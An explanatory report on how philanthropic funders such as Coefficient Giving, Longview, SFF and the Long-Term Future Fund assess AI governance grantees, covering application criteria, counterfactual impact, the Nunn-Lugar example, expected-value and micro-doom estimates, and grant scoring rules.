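# How philanthropic funders evaluate the impact of AI governance grantees

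## The funders, the grantees and why impact is hard to measure

AI governance means the laws, company policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies do much of the work themselves, and a good part of the rest depends on a few philanthropic funders. Most of these funders mainly want to prevent a catastrophe, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. An AI governance grantee is an organisation or person that such a funder pays to study, propose, teach or advocate rules for AI. The funder has to judge whether this work does any good when the grantee applies and again when the grant runs out. A think tank that briefs a senator has much less evidence of its impact than a charity that hands out malaria nets, which can count the nets and compare death rates.

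### What grantees produce

Some grantees do research. Early ones included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, mentions both, along with scholarships, career advice, and training for officials and companies. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that by 2024 it was funding work on national policy, industry self-regulation, international coordination, tracking AI trends and developing talent. Other grantees write draft rules, brief the officials who might adopt them, or host talks between governments. A few, such as the Center for AI Policy in Washington, have lobbied Congress directly.

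US tax law divides this work between two kinds of nonprofit. Donors to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary charity, can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits how much the charity may lobby for or against particular legislation. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. A funder whose own rules restrict it to charities can therefore pay for the research behind a bill but for little of the campaign to pass it.

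### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate applicants and recommend grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from global health to farm animal welfare, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems themselves behave safely, received $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. The letter gives no comparable figure for AI governance.

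An outsider could not work out a figure from the public grants database either, because, as Berger explained, it generally leaves out money that other donors give on Open Philanthropy's advice. Many grants also pay for several things. When Open Philanthropy listed the 37 grants it had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance, it estimated that 22 were more than 90% governance and the other 15 were a smaller share, but it called these estimates "just guesses".

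Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. It offers tailored recommendations to people giving over $1 million a year, who can then fund grantees directly or give to a fund that Longview's grantmakers manage. It directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its causes, which include nuclear weapons, and counted six AI grantmakers on its staff at the start of 2026. The closest available figure to an AI total is for its *Frontier AI Fund*, a private fund that raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Those organisations do engineering and research as well as advocacy, so the governance share is again unknown.

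The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and sometimes from other donors. It asks a panel of outside "recommenders" to estimate how much good each applicant would do with further money, and combines their estimates into recommended grants. Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, which SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). An Effective Altruism Forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, used the websites of the 89 recommended organisations to classify them by cause area and put AI's share of the money at 86%, without separating governance from technical work. For the main track of its 2026 round, SFF planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million with six recommenders (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*).

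The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a much smaller scale. EA Funds, the programme that runs it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, many of them to individuals. They total just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Part-time managers made the decisions, usually committing 3 to 10 hours a week, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by the fund's former chair, Asya Bergal. The managers are now stepping down and closing the fund. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them explained that they had better uses for their time, that other funders had arrived, and that unusual grants, some of them close to policy, had caused legal trouble for the charity that houses the fund. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and starts with about $1 million.

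Longview Philanthropy is also closing its own small public fund to concentrate on major donors, according to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page. The two closures matter for outside checks on funders because Giving What We Can, which assesses grantmakers on behalf of ordinary donors, had relied on these two funds for its giving on catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible evaluators for 2026 and found only one ready for assessment, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. It has put off assessing the others, including the Transformative AI Fund, until early 2027, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

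Older and broader foundations also fund AI governance, often with other aims. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, which builds on exploratory grants to institutions such as Stanford's Hoover Institution. The European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund, has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to public interest groups that seek accountability for AI, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

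The four main funders are less independent of one another than they appear. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF. Most of the LTFF's final funds will go out through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses SFF's allocation method and whose first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz. Support from two of these funders for the same grantee therefore may not reflect two independent judgments.

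### From a grant to an outcome: the Nunn-Lugar Act

Funders usually ask how a grantee's work is supposed to produce the outcome they want. The answer, called a theory of change, lays out the steps from the grantee's activities to that outcome. Open Philanthropy began its account of its AI governance grants with a historical example of such steps, one of the stories it said "help inspire and inform" its giving.

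In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force, for which Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, and others wrote a report on who would control the arsenal. Shortly before the report came out, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for Carter and his co-authors to present it to two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with three Senate staff members. The bill became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

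For a policy success the paper trail is unusually good. Even so, each link leaves an evaluator something to assume.

| Link in the chain | Evidence for it | What an evaluator must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| The foundations' money produced the report | Published histories; Nunn's own understanding that Carnegie paid | Carter and his co-authors would not have written it with other money |
| The report reached the senators | The meeting that Carnegie's president arranged | Nobody else would have brought them the same argument in time |
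| The report moved them | Nunn's remark in 1995 that it had an "astounding effect" | Nunn remembered the cause correctly four years on |
| The senators' bill became law | Carter's part in the drafting; the Act itself | No similar bill would have passed without the report |
| The Act removed weapons | The programme's count of warheads and missiles | The successor states would not have dismantled them anyway |
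| Removing weapons prevented a catastrophe | None | Thieves, smugglers or hostile states would have got hold of some |

The right-hand column is about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. For a law, this is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*, where *p*₁ is the chance that the law passes with the grant, *p*₀ the chance that it passes without, and *V* the value of having the law. The documents are mostly evidence about *p*₁. As for *p*₀, Carter and William Perry, another defence secretary, recalled in 2000 that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme" when Carter gave his briefing, which suggests that the law might have passed without the grant. Carter had good reason to play up his own report, so the admission deserves some weight.

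It is hard to say how much this reduces the foundations' credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report raised the chance of the Act passing from 50% to 90%. The foundations then added 40 percentage points to the chance of a very valuable law. If the senators' own scheme instead already had an 85% chance, they added five. The meeting, the drafting session and Nunn's later praise could look the same in both cases. The report's main effect may also have been to get the Act passed sooner, and a few months may have mattered a lot while Soviet command was breaking down.

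A separate problem is attribution, which means deciding how much of an outcome is due to one grantee or funder among many. Counterfactual reasoning can assign shares of credit that don't add up to 100%. If a bill needed the support of two senators and would have failed if it had lost either one, each can claim full credit for the Act, and their claims add up to 200%. If either of two foundations would have paid for an entire task force alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither can claim any credit, even though together they paid for all of it. A funder can adopt a rule for sharing credit, but any such rule is a convention, and two funders with different conventions will report different impact from the same facts.

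We also know about this case because it succeeded. Foundations have paid for many task forces whose reports changed nothing, and a fair estimate of what such reports achieve would have to include them. Open Philanthropy used the Act only to show that technology governance can have a very large effect, and conceded that it might never fund anything as good in AI governance. It accepted that risk because of its commitment to hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, since a few large successes should make up for the rest. EA Funds likewise expects most grants from its new fund to "yield no or modest returns".

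In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme for people entering AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This success in building a field took years to become visible. A funder that gives in this way learns little from any single failure, and a reviewer who assesses 18 grantees after nine months may find no major success even if the funder chose well.

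### What every evaluation runs into

Most of these funders want to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. In its list of biggest wins, Coefficient Giving reports over 100,000 lives saved through its global health work and 3 billion farm animals better off. For AI, it claims to have "jumpstarted the field" but gives no figure for risk reduced. The Nunn-Lugar programme also aimed to prevent a catastrophe, but it could measure its progress by counting missiles. Evaluators of AI governance mostly use intermediate goals, such as a law passed or an expert placed in a ministry, and then have to argue that the goal matters. When Open Philanthropy described its strategy, it had no firm list of such goals, and it did not know whether achieving some of them would do good or harm, a problem it called sign uncertainty. More than five years later, Coefficient Giving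 still has no single theory of change for AI. Funding a range of approaches is a reasonable response to this uncertainty, but it leaves grant reviewers without a common standard.

Many people try to influence the same policy, some of them in opposing directions. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing a model, but the governor vetoed it. Berger described a newly organised lobby against AI safety regulation that year and admitted that he had not foreseen its strength. He could not tell how much of the opposition was inevitable, and he wondered whether oversteps by safety advocates had helped to provoke it. Anyone evaluating a group that worked on the bill faces the same uncertainty, because the veto is consistent with the group having done well against a stronger opponent or having helped to create that opponent.

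Much of the work is also confidential. An official who takes advice from an advocacy group may not want to admit it, and the public case for the Carnegie report depends heavily on what Nunn and Carter chose to reveal in 1995 and 2000. Grantees sometimes ask not to be named. The LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and Bergal and colleagues left 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, out of the public report at their request. Longview Philanthropy sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects. The donors may know a good deal about how such a project went, but everyone else has to rely on the funder's account.

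## What funders ask for before making a grant

Until 25 January 2026, anyone with a plan for AI governance work could apply to Coefficient Giving through an open call. It closed the call so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps to fill, but its *Request for Proposals* still describes in detail what the field's largest funder wants to know about an applicant. The LTFF and SFF also relied on application forms. Longview mostly finds projects itself and does more of the research on them.

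### Coefficient Giving's open call

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals covered six subjects: technical tools for making rules work, government policy, AI companies' own safety policies, international agreements, law, and analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Applicants began with a short expression-of-interest form. Coefficient Giving advised them to spend no more than an hour on it, assuming they already had a plan. It aimed to answer most people within a week and everyone within three, usually without feedback.

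Applicants who passed the earlier stage wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient Giving expected to take two to six hours. If staff liked the proposal, they introduced the applicant to a grant investigator, and the two worked out the details and a final budget. Including the earlier stage, the forms took three to seven hours, while an ordinary first grant could be as much as $4 million over two years. Seven hours is too short to document a policy institute's impact, so much of the evidence probably came from conversations with the investigator or from what staff already knew about the applicant.

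An applicant's chances also depended on how many other people applied. In October 2024 the call had drawn more applications than staff could handle, so Coefficient Giving raised its standards at both written stages. It acknowledged that it would now reject some proposals it would earlier have advanced. A rejection from this call is therefore weak evidence that a project was bad.

Staff could also share an application with more than 20 other philanthropists if the applicant agreed. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier copy of the call, estimated that these donors would give over $50 million to such work in 2024, though they did not act on most of the recommendations they received.

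### The six criteria

Coefficient Giving publishes six criteria, which it applies "holistically" and describes as an incomplete list. At the first stage, staff look mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgment.

An applicant needs a theory of change, meaning a plausible way to make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and the proposed activities have to follow from it. For example, a proposal would fail this requirement if it argued convincingly that governments need early warning of AI accidents but requested money for a conference that wouldn't provide any. For research, Coefficient Giving suggests asking whether any of the likely findings would change what a company or government should do.

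Track record means similar projects that the applicant has managed well. Coefficient Giving also accepts other signs of promise, since a new group has no past projects to show. It prefers researchers who have already produced good work and have the support of a think tank or university. Less experienced applicants can strengthen their applications by naming advisers who know the subject.

Strategic judgment is the ability to make sensible decisions when time or information is short. Coefficient Giving looks for people who explain how they reached their conclusions and who consider how large a problem is.

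Starting with these three makes sense because a careful budget is no use if the project would not reduce any risk. But staff have to assess an applicant's judgment from a form that took an hour to write, and applicants who know how the staff think have an advantage. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that knowing its general outlook will probably improve their odds, though it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

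In the full review, staff examine all three criteria more closely and add the others. On project risks, Coefficient Giving wants applicants to show that they can tell which dangers are large and likely and have thought about how to respond to them, rather than list everything that could go wrong. According to the published description of cost-effectiveness, staff consider whether the budget is reasonable for the project's goals and whether the project would burden other people, such as by taking up outside evaluators' time. The description does not call for an estimate of risk reduced per dollar.

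Coefficient Giving usually starts with a grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Once it has seen some results, it considers renewing the grant, perhaps for more money. If clear evidence of success comes early, it may add money before the first grant ends. It prefers to leave smaller projects to other funders, but invites their organisers to apply if those funders have turned them down. One such funder is the LTFF's successor, which typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

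Applicants could request money for a particular project or for general support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for general support because such requests are broader and harder to assess. General support also pays for work that the organisation has not planned yet, so the investigator has to rely more on its past work than when judging a single project. Coefficient Giving therefore expected these applicants to have a solid record and to continue with work close to their earlier successes. It also looked for signs of good management, such as up-to-date accounts, adequate reserves, and earlier projects that finished on time and within budget. An organisation that wanted to try something very different was better off applying for a project grant.

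### Longview's investigation

Longview Philanthropy's staff and its network of experts draw up a long list of promising projects, and its grantmakers investigate the best of them in two stages. Longview's *Grantmaking* lists the questions for each stage. In the first, the grantmaker works out what the grant's biggest effects would be and which premises the case for it depends on. They assess how competent the key people are, how similar work has gone, how cost-effective the grant looks, why it might fail and what harm it could do. They also consider what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant.

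Longview asks its own staff about a grant's counterfactual impact, meaning whether the work would happen without the money. Applicants have an interest in saying it would not. A grantmaker who knows the other funders can at least find out whether one of them is about to pay for the work.

In the second stage, the grantmaker tries to answer the remaining questions, settles the budget and makes concrete predictions about the grant's effects. If at least two members of the team consider the opportunity exceptional, Longview recommends it to donors in a written report. The report contains the best case against the grant, Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway, and probabilities for the main outcomes.

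The predictions are useful because someone can check them later. If a grantmaker writes that a new institute will "strengthen the debate on AI accidents", almost any result will fit. If they write that there is a 40% chance that a state legislature will adopt the institute's reporting rule by the end of 2027, a donor can look up what happened. After twenty or thirty such predictions, the donor can see whether the grantmaker tends to be too hopeful. The case against the grant is harder to rely on, since the organisation that writes it wants the donor to approve the grant.

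Longview Philanthropy does not investigate every grant at length. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, mentions "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted". Short investigations make sense in American policy work, because a bill may reach a vote before a long one ends. Longview's published list of questions is therefore better evidence of what it aims for than of what it did in any one case.

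### The LTFF and SFF forms

Some of the wording of the LTFF's former application form appears on a Manifund test page, *private test 2024 may 15 1542* (2024). Applicants had to outline past successes and failures that would help the fund judge whether they could carry out the project. Those with little to show could offer other evidence that the project would succeed, and anyone who had received an earlier grant from EA Funds had to explain how it had gone. Applicants then described the steps they would take, their goal, how they would know if they had reached it, and how reaching it would lead to an impact on the world.

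Applying to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was meant to be quick. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, by a guest manager at a sister fund, estimates that an application takes under two hours once the applicant has a plan, and mentions successful applicants who spent ten minutes. Polish did not matter much, because fund managers could ask follow-up questions. For its first round of 2025, the LTFF kept a fast track for urgent projects but warned that the bar there would be "substantially higher" (*Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*).

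SFF asks for much more information about money and organisation. In an older version of its form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, it asked for an organisation chart, anonymised pay figures for staff the grant might support, and a budget of one page or less. It also asked applicants how confident they were that they would spend the money as planned, if possible in percentages, but not how likely the project was to achieve results.

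SFF also asked what the applicant would do with about half the money, which other funders it was approaching, who had already refused and why, and which earlier supporters had reduced their funding or left. The answers help reviewers judge whether the grant is needed, and a funder who left after several years may know something important about the organisation. But reviewers also learn other funders' conclusions before reaching their own. If one funder turned an institute down for a poor reason, the next may give the refusal more weight than it deserves. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, invites applications from small projects that other funders have rejected.

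SFF gave applicants one to three sentences to explain how their organisation would improve "humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing". In a longer attachment, it asked for the organisation's most important contributions so far, with 2 to 10 documents to demonstrate them. Applicants had to explain how much of any joint work was their own. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, posted its answer online, listing five projects, most with links. A reviewer can follow the links to confirm that the projects took place, but has to judge independently how much good they did.

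Reviewers read some applications more closely than others. An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is guaranteed a place in the main process only after one of about 40 people, whom SFF calls speculators, awards it a small, fast grant, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. In the 2026 round, SFF requires its recommenders to "at least" skim every application that has received such a grant, but does not require them to evaluate each one fully. For some applicants, the three sentences on impact may be most of what a recommender reads.

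*Grant applications and grand narratives*, written by an applicant to both funds, objected to their questions about impact. The author wanted money for narrow projects, such as testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies, and felt pushed to invent a story in which the project would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction. The author argued that such questions reward people who do not mind exaggerating, put off those who are honest about their doubts, and favour insiders. The author had once won funding after writing only that a project would improve reasoning among effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, but would not have dared to write so little without knowing how the judges thought. A former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a large American foundation, agreed, and described looking instead for talented people already working on a problem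 who lacked only money.

That alternative relies even more on the grantmaker's opinion of people. A better suggestion in the post is to ask applicants for a range of results, from the 5th percentile to the 99.9th. An applicant could then describe both a likely modest result and an unlikely large one without pretending that the large one was the plan. This would suit funders who expect most grants to achieve little, and it would give them a forecast to compare with the outcome.

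Some newer application forms are shorter still. Lightcone Commons, the platform that will distribute most of the LTFF's last money, requires answers to only four questions, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The questions cover what applicants are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistics. None is about impact, so evaluators have to work it out themselves unless the applicant volunteers a case. Astralis Foundation says the first application for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its call for governance projects outside the United States and China, takes under an hour. Most grants will be $100,000 to $2 million, and the call closes on 23 October 2026.

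### References and outside advisers

SFF's main form has no question about references, and neither Coefficient Giving's criteria nor Longview's list of questions mentions them. All three funders can still consult other people. Coefficient Giving may send an application to outside advisers, and warns that this can delay even the first reply. Longview's grantmakers discuss possible grants with colleagues and external experts. SFF can share an application with anyone it recruits as a reviewer, and tells applicants that some reviewers may look more favorably on those who allow wider sharing, because outsiders can then check the facts.

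An adviser assesses the proposed work, while a referee assesses the applicant. A lawyer can tell a funder whether a draft rule would survive in court without having met the person who wrote it. A former employer may know nothing about the rule but can say whether the applicant finishes projects.

In this small community, funders may prefer references from people they know. For example, in a related programme for people who run effective altruism groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Funding Approved Organizer* form favours referees whose work and thinking the staff are likely to know. Staff may also contact such people without telling the applicant. A funder can interpret praise better when it knows whether the referee praises everyone, and someone the applicant did not choose may be more candid. But the best referee for an institute may be someone whom none of the funders covered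 in this report know, such as a congressional aide who has used its drafts for two years.

### What an institute could submit, and what a funder could check

Larkfield, a hypothetical policy institute with four staff in Washington, wants $600,000 a year for two years to draft rules that would require AI companies to report serious accidents to the government. Under Coefficient Giving's six criteria, it could submit the following.

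| Criterion | What Larkfield could submit | What a funder can check | What a funder has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | A plan to draft a reporting rule, brief committee staff and get the rule into a bill | Whether the committee handles this subject and has a suitable bill | Whether accident reports would help prevent a catastrophe |
| Track record | Three published reports and an amendment that a state committee accepted | The reports, and the date and wording of the amendment | How much the committee relied on Larkfield |
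| Strategic judgment | A memo from last year on why it gave up a plan to license AI developers | That it wrote the memo then and did stop the work | Whether giving up the plan was wise |
| Project risks | Its main worry, that a weak federal rule could override stronger state laws, and what it would do about it | Whether the draft bill overrides state law | Whether Larkfield has missed a bigger danger |
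| Cost-effectiveness | A yearly budget of $450,000 for staff, $90,000 for legal review and $60,000 for travel and rent | Pay, price quotes and the total | Whether the likely results are worth $600,000 a year |
| Scale | A request for $1.2 million in all, and a smaller plan at $350,000 a year | Its reserves and pledges from other donors | Whether four people could use more money well |

The amendment is the best evidence in the table. Suppose Larkfield sent the committee a draft in March that gave companies 72 hours to report an accident, and in May the committee adopted an amendment with the same deadline and two of Larkfield's sentences. The shared wording makes it very likely that someone on the committee used the draft, but it doesn't show what the committee would have done without it. Perhaps the committee would have set no deadline. Or perhaps another group had asked for 24 hours, and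 the committee used Larkfield's draft as an excuse to choose a weaker rule.

A funder could settle some of this by calling the aide who handled the bill, if the aide was willing to talk. Publications and budgets leave even more unanswered, because a publication shows only that Larkfield can finish a report, and a budget shows only where the money would go.

Evidence about people is harder to check, but a funder needs it. Over two years Larkfield will face choices that nobody could foresee when writing a proposal, such as whether to support a compromise that removes half of its rule. An investigator who spends an hour questioning the director about the abandoned licensing plan may learn more about how Larkfield will handle such choices than from reading another ten publications. But two investigators can form opposite impressions, and nobody will find out later who was right unless each writes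 down a prediction.

In the criteria, questions and forms described here, no funder requires an independent evaluation of the applicant's earlier work, or confirmation from an official or legislator that they used it. Applicants also do not have to estimate how much they would reduce the risk of a catastrophe or what would have happened to a policy without them, or compare a place where they worked with a similar one where they did not. SFF's question about half the money concerns the applicant's own plans, and Longview's staff answer its question about the counterfactual.

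An investigator may still ask for any of this in conversation. Insisting on it would often be unreasonable for small or new grantees, since a $30,000 independent review would use up 15% of a $200,000 grant, and officials may not want to be named. Requiring it is easier to justify when an organisation has already spent several million dollars on the same kind of advocacy and wants more funding.

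## How funders estimate impact and combine their judgments

A funder that has read Larkfield's reports and called the committee aide still has to decide whether the institute's plan is worth $1.2 million. It needs to estimate how much good the grant would do on average, including cases where the grant fails or backfires. Grantmakers often disagree about these estimates, so the funder also needs a way to combine their judgments into a decision.

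### Grants that could do harm

The standard method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with a $1 million grant and an unspecified unit of social benefit. In the first version, the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. In the second, it has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of achieving nothing.

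| | Chance of +100 | Chance of nothing | Chance of −100 | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that can also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

The second grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first. A hits-based funder can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do damage.

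If a grant has a chance *p* of doing an amount of good *V* and a chance *q* of doing the same amount of harm, its expected value is (*p* − *q*) × *V*. When *p* and *q* are equal, the expected value is zero, however large *V* is. So a funder can't justify a policy grant just by pointing out how dangerous AI might be.

Open Philanthropy faced sign uncertainty (not knowing whether an action would do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in some of its other work, such as technical AI safety research. It gave the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It was also unsure whether speeding up AI development in general would be good, because the resulting economic growth might make politics more cooperative, but there would be less time to prepare.

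The problem is worse for advocacy than for research because advocates have to pick a side. A researcher who studies a proposed law can conclude that it would do harm, and a funder can then decline to support it. Suppose a study could show in advance whether the second grant in the example above would do harm. The funder would then make the grant only when it was safe, which would raise the expected value from 20 units back to 40. The study would add 20 units, as much as the grant itself. Real studies are rarely so conclusive, but the calculation helps explain why Open Philanthropy put research into which goals to pursue at the top of its list of priorities, and funded advocacy for goals it already believed in.

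An advocacy group can also get in the way of others. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one of the LTFF's managers gave the example of persuading California's government to make companies report certain AI failures. Several groups could not pursue that at once without interfering with each other. A weak paper usually goes unread, but a weak group that approaches officials first may exhaust their patience.

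Even managers at the same fund disagreed about which policies would help. When someone asked whether the LTFF would fund advocacy for a global moratorium on advanced AI, one manager strongly supported such work. Another was unsure whether it would do good or harm, partly because computing power could build up during a pause and make AI development jump ahead once the pause ended (an "overhang"). That manager thought few colleagues shared this doubt.

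### The funding bar

A grant with a positive expected value may still not be worth making, because the money could do more elsewhere. The funding bar is the lowest value per dollar that a funder will accept. If the bar were one unit per $40,000, the first grant in Open Philanthropy's example would pass and the second would fail. Open Philanthropy says it often did not prioritise a goal because uncertainty about whether the goal was good or bad on balance lowered its expected value too much.

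Open Philanthropy's traditional bar was "100x", meaning a grant should produce benefits worth about 100 times its cost. For details, it referred readers to a post about the charities recommended by GiveWell, which mainly work on health in poor countries. Open Philanthropy was still deciding what bar to use for grants aimed at the long-term future, including those for AI governance.

The Long-Term Future Fund tried to show applicants and donors where its funding bar was in *The grant decision boundary*, which describes fictionalised versions of grants the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. Donors can then decide whether a few more projects of that kind are worth funding. Zhang recalled that in 2021 and 2022 the fund had also tried to match its bar to Open Philanthropy's. A shared bar makes sense if two funders want to spend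 their combined money well, but it also means that if one narrowly rejects a project, the other probably will too.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay of advice to a new grantmaker, argues that finding outstanding projects matters much more than decisions close to the funding bar. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good adds as much value as spending another $9 million at the bar. Moving it to a project at 1.5 times the bar adds the equivalent of only $500,000, as does stopping a $1 million grant to a project at half the bar. On this view, grantmakers should spend less time comparing applications and more time working out which projects ought to exist.

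This advice is harder to follow in policy work, where a project that looks ten times as good as an ordinary grant might instead do an equal amount of harm. If the chance of that harm is 30%, the project is worth only four times as much as an ordinary grant, and the gain from choosing it falls from $9 million to $3 million. At 45%, it is no better than an ordinary grant. A grantmaker who looks for high-impact policy projects therefore has to spend some of the time saved on checking whether each one would be beneficial.

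### Counting micro-dooms

The units in Open Philanthropy's example could be anything. For AI, some grantmakers have proposed the micro-doom, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points averts 100 micro-dooms. In principle, a funder could compare a lobbying campaign with a research fellowship by dividing the micro-dooms each averts by its cost.

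In an online discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a guest manager at the LTFF estimated impact in micro-dooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of doom. The first estimate was for a campaign to regulate the training of the most advanced AI systems. The manager gave the law a 4% chance of passing and guessed that, if it passed, it would reduce the probability of doom by one percentage point. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.01 gives an expected reduction of 0.0004, or 400 micro-dooms.

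The second estimate was for one year of research by an average participant in the MATS training programme. The manager assumed that the field had put in 3,000 person-years of work and had solved 1% of the technical problem of making AI safe. The manager also assumed that solving the whole problem would be half of what humanity needs to survive. The participant's year was then worth 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or a little under two micro-dooms.

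Neither estimate included a cost. In the question session that Zhang hosted, one manager put the cost of an additional safety researcher at roughly $100,000 a year. At that rate, the MATS participant averts a micro-doom for about $60,000, and the campaign would be equally cost-effective even if it cost $24 million. Two changes to the assumptions can eliminate the large advantage that these figures appear to give advocacy.

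The first change accounts for counterfactual impact. If the law would have had a 3% chance of passing without the campaign, the campaign averts 100 micro-dooms instead of 400. The second accounts for sign uncertainty, the possibility that the law does harm. The manager warned that a badly designed law might create a licensing body that the industry soon controls, which could raise the risk by five percentage points. If a law that passes has a one in six chance of doing this, and otherwise lowers the risk by one point, the expected value is zero. If the chance is one in four, the campaign adds 200 micro-dooms.

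The manager called both estimates "terrible" but better than nothing, and expected that ten hours of work on each would narrow the uncertainty a good deal. A participant in the same discussion doubted this, because the claim that solving the technical problem is half of what humanity needs could mean two things. Solving it might halve the risk this century, or it might complete half of the work but hardly reduce the risk until the other half is done. The two readings give completely different estimates. The participant worried that a final number would mislead donors who did not know how uncertain it was, and wanted charities to publish their calculations so that readers could see their assumptions.

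Another LTFF manager suggested to the head of an advocacy group that funders might compare projects by micro-dooms per dollar. When asked about this later, the manager had changed position, saying that cost-effectiveness had proved very difficult to estimate correctly and that grantmakers mostly had to use their best qualitative judgment. The manager believed that most other grantmakers agreed.

The advocate replied that even a rough number would probably be more accurate than a judgment made without one, and that funders should at least be able to compare two grants to within a factor of about ten. If they couldn't, he argued, they didn't know enough to choose between individual projects and should instead fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy.

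He is right that an order-of-magnitude estimate would help. If one grant really averts 400 micro-dooms and another averts two, a threefold error in either number would not change which grant looks better. But the calculation above shows that reasonable assumptions can move the campaign's estimate from plus 400 to minus 200, which changes whether the campaign appears to help or harm. His fallback has the same weakness, because identifying the most effective category requires the estimates he has just given up on.

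The calculation is more useful for finding out what two grantmakers disagree about. If one thinks a law has a 5% chance of being captured by industry and the other thinks 25%, they know what to investigate next. If they say only that a campaign seems "promising" or "unpromising", they may argue for a long time without finding the source of their disagreement. Zhang thought good funders would have detailed estimates of this kind and careful reviews of past grants, but admitted that "we aren't very competent."

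### Scores and approvals

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave each application a numerical score based on a manager's overall judgment. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that one manager, the principal investigator, weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of its history and 2.9 by August 2023, when money was short. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a manager explained that a score of zero meant no impact. A negative score therefore meant that the manager expected harm.

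When a fund averages its managers' scores, one strong objection can block a grant. With a threshold of 2.9, a project passes if three managers each give it a 3. If two managers give a project a 5 and the third gives it −2, the average is 2.7 and it fails. This protects the fund against harmful projects, but it also favours projects that everybody likes moderately over those that one person loves. The scale adds to this bias because a manager can't give more than a 5, even to a project they think is 50 times as good as a typical grant. This scoring made it harder for the LTFF to fund "weird things" that its managers personally believed in, which it wanted to do.

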